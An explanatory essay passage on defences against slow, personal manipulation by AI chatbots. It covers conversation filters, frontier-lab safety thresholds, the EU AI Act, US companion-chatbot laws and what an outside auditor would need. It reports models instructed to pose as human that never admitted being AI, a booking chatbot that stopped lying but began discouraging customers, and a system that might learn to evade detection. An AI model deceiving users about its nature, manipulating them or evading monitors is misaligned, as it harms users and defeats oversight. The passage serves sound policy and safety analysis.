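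Gressel and colleagues propose that filters should assess the whole conversation, for example by looking for unusually fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money. But a gang's AI may never mention money if a human specialist takes over for the last stage. The gang could also split the conversation between several accounts, or run an open model on its own computers, where no provider can monitor it. A filter that looks for fast-growing intimacy would also flag many ordinary romances.

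The models themselves offered little protection. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to pose as a human, then asked each one in five ways whether it was an AI. In 300 attempts, no model disclosed that it was an AI.

### Google keeps a threshold, and OpenAI drops one

Some companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise extra precautions if a model reaches one. Google DeepMind (2025) added one for harmful manipulation that September. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage.

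The threshold's wording could cover influence over months, but the published tests don't measure it. In those tests, nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, people typically had one conversation about one subject. The threshold also gives no figure for how large a change would count as substantial.

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a form of misuse, meaning harm that other people do with its models. The threshold therefore doesn't cover Google steering its own users, or a habit of flattery that a model picked up in training. A separate part of the framework deals with models that might evade human control. For some other dangers, the company also tracks a lower level of ability that could cause significant but not severe harm, though it has no such level for manipulation.

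Google DeepMind decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. If an equally capable model with weaker protections is already available from a rival, the company can also count that as a reason to release its own, since doing so would add little risk.

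Persuasion was one of the four risks in OpenAI's original 2023 Preparedness Framework, which set out the dangerous abilities the company would test for. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, when the revised framework limited its tracked categories to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

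Both approaches give slow harm a lower priority. OpenAI's last condition nearly excludes it, and Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of a manipulative model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That reasoning makes more sense for a propaganda campaign, which journalists can expose, than for private conversations, where nobody else may notice until the harm is done.

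### What European law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads someone to make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
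- This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

Another ban covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A regulator doesn't have to show that a company intended to distort anyone's behaviour if its system had that effect. The rule could therefore cover manipulation that a model learned during training, although a company might argue that a technique nobody chose isn't "purposefully" manipulative. The Act's introductory text also recognises harm that builds up over time, so slow influence isn't excluded.

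It would still be hard to prove. The lonely man would need to show that he'd have made up with his sister if he hadn't used the chatbot, and that losing touch with her was a significant harm. Experiments can't test this directly because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm, which is a reason Akbulut and colleagues give for measuring smaller effects. A regulator would probably have to rely on records of real use.

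The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most powerful models must assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, agreeing to assess manipulation in Europe even though it had dropped persuasion from its own framework.

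The code mainly addresses the manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It specifically mentions hard-to-detect influence across several exchanges. It would cover a head of government as an individual target, but the lonely man only as one of a great many users.

### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to chatbots that offer companionship. Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

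New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. It also requires reminders for users of all ages that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues.

These rules could help in an emergency, or with someone who has been fooled into thinking a chatbot is a person, but they do little about manipulation by a chatbot that admits to being an AI. Knowing that he is talking to an AI doesn't make the lonely man any less attached to it. He would also never receive a break reminder, because he is an adult with only an hour to spare each evening.

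An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed, and the final law doesn't stop a companion chatbot from making an adult feel guilty for saying goodbye.

### Which manipulators would these measures stop?

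| Measure | Criminal or state | Provider steering its users | Habit learned in training | System with its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent warning tool | Only if it can read the target's messages | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, unless the system learns to avoid detection |
| Asking for a comparison | No | Yes, for simple purchases | Rarely | Rarely |
| Filter that checks single messages | Catches crude scams | No, since the provider controls it | Unlikely | Unlikely |
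| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | Yes, if the harm is severe | No | No | No, but another threshold may apply |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Bans it, but criminals may be out of reach | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Possibly | Possibly |
| California's SB 243 | Very little | Only by requiring disclosure and crisis procedures | Same | Same |

None of these measures is likely to detect a chatbot that agrees with someone slightly too much every evening. DISARM counts the manipulative replies in a conversation, but it might never count mild agreement as manipulative. Training the behaviour out may not work either. After training, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began discouraging customers.

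Detecting slow influence requires comparing a person's beliefs and behaviour at the start and months later. It also requires estimating how that person would have changed without the chatbot.

### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor would need each user's conversations linked over months, with names removed, rather than a sample of separate conversations. The company would also have to provide the system prompts, the chatbot's notes about users, and the dates it changed models. The auditor could then check whether a subject such as a user's family comes up more often over time, and whether the user or the chatbot brings it up.

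To find out whether the chatbot changed anyone, the auditor would need to compare similar users who received different versions, because conversations alone wouldn't show it. Companies already run such comparisons as A/B tests, so an auditor could ask for the results, including those for versions the company decided not to release. The tests would need to run for longer than a week and measure more than engagement. Useful measures would include spending, surveys of people's views and relationships, and whether people who cancelled were glad they had.

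The number of users needed depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two equal groups is:

people in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in SD)²

An auditor would need about 120 people in each group to detect an effect as large as the open conversation had in the eight-week political trial (0.36 SD), but about 14,000 in each to detect the covert effect (0.034 SD). If a chatbot shifted only 2% of its users, by a full SD each, the average effect would be 0.02 SD, and the auditor would need about 40,000 in each group. Outside researchers would struggle to recruit that many people for several months, but a large provider could easily study that many of its existing users.

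Such records would be very private. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They argue that tools like theirs should run on the user's own device, because a system that monitors conversations for manipulation could also identify the users who are easiest to manipulate. An auditor could reduce this risk by running the analysis on the company's computers and exporting only the totals.

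That wouldn't work for a criminal who runs an open model, since no company would hold the records. But the messages would still be on the target's phone, where a relative or a bank's fraud team could read them if the target agreed.
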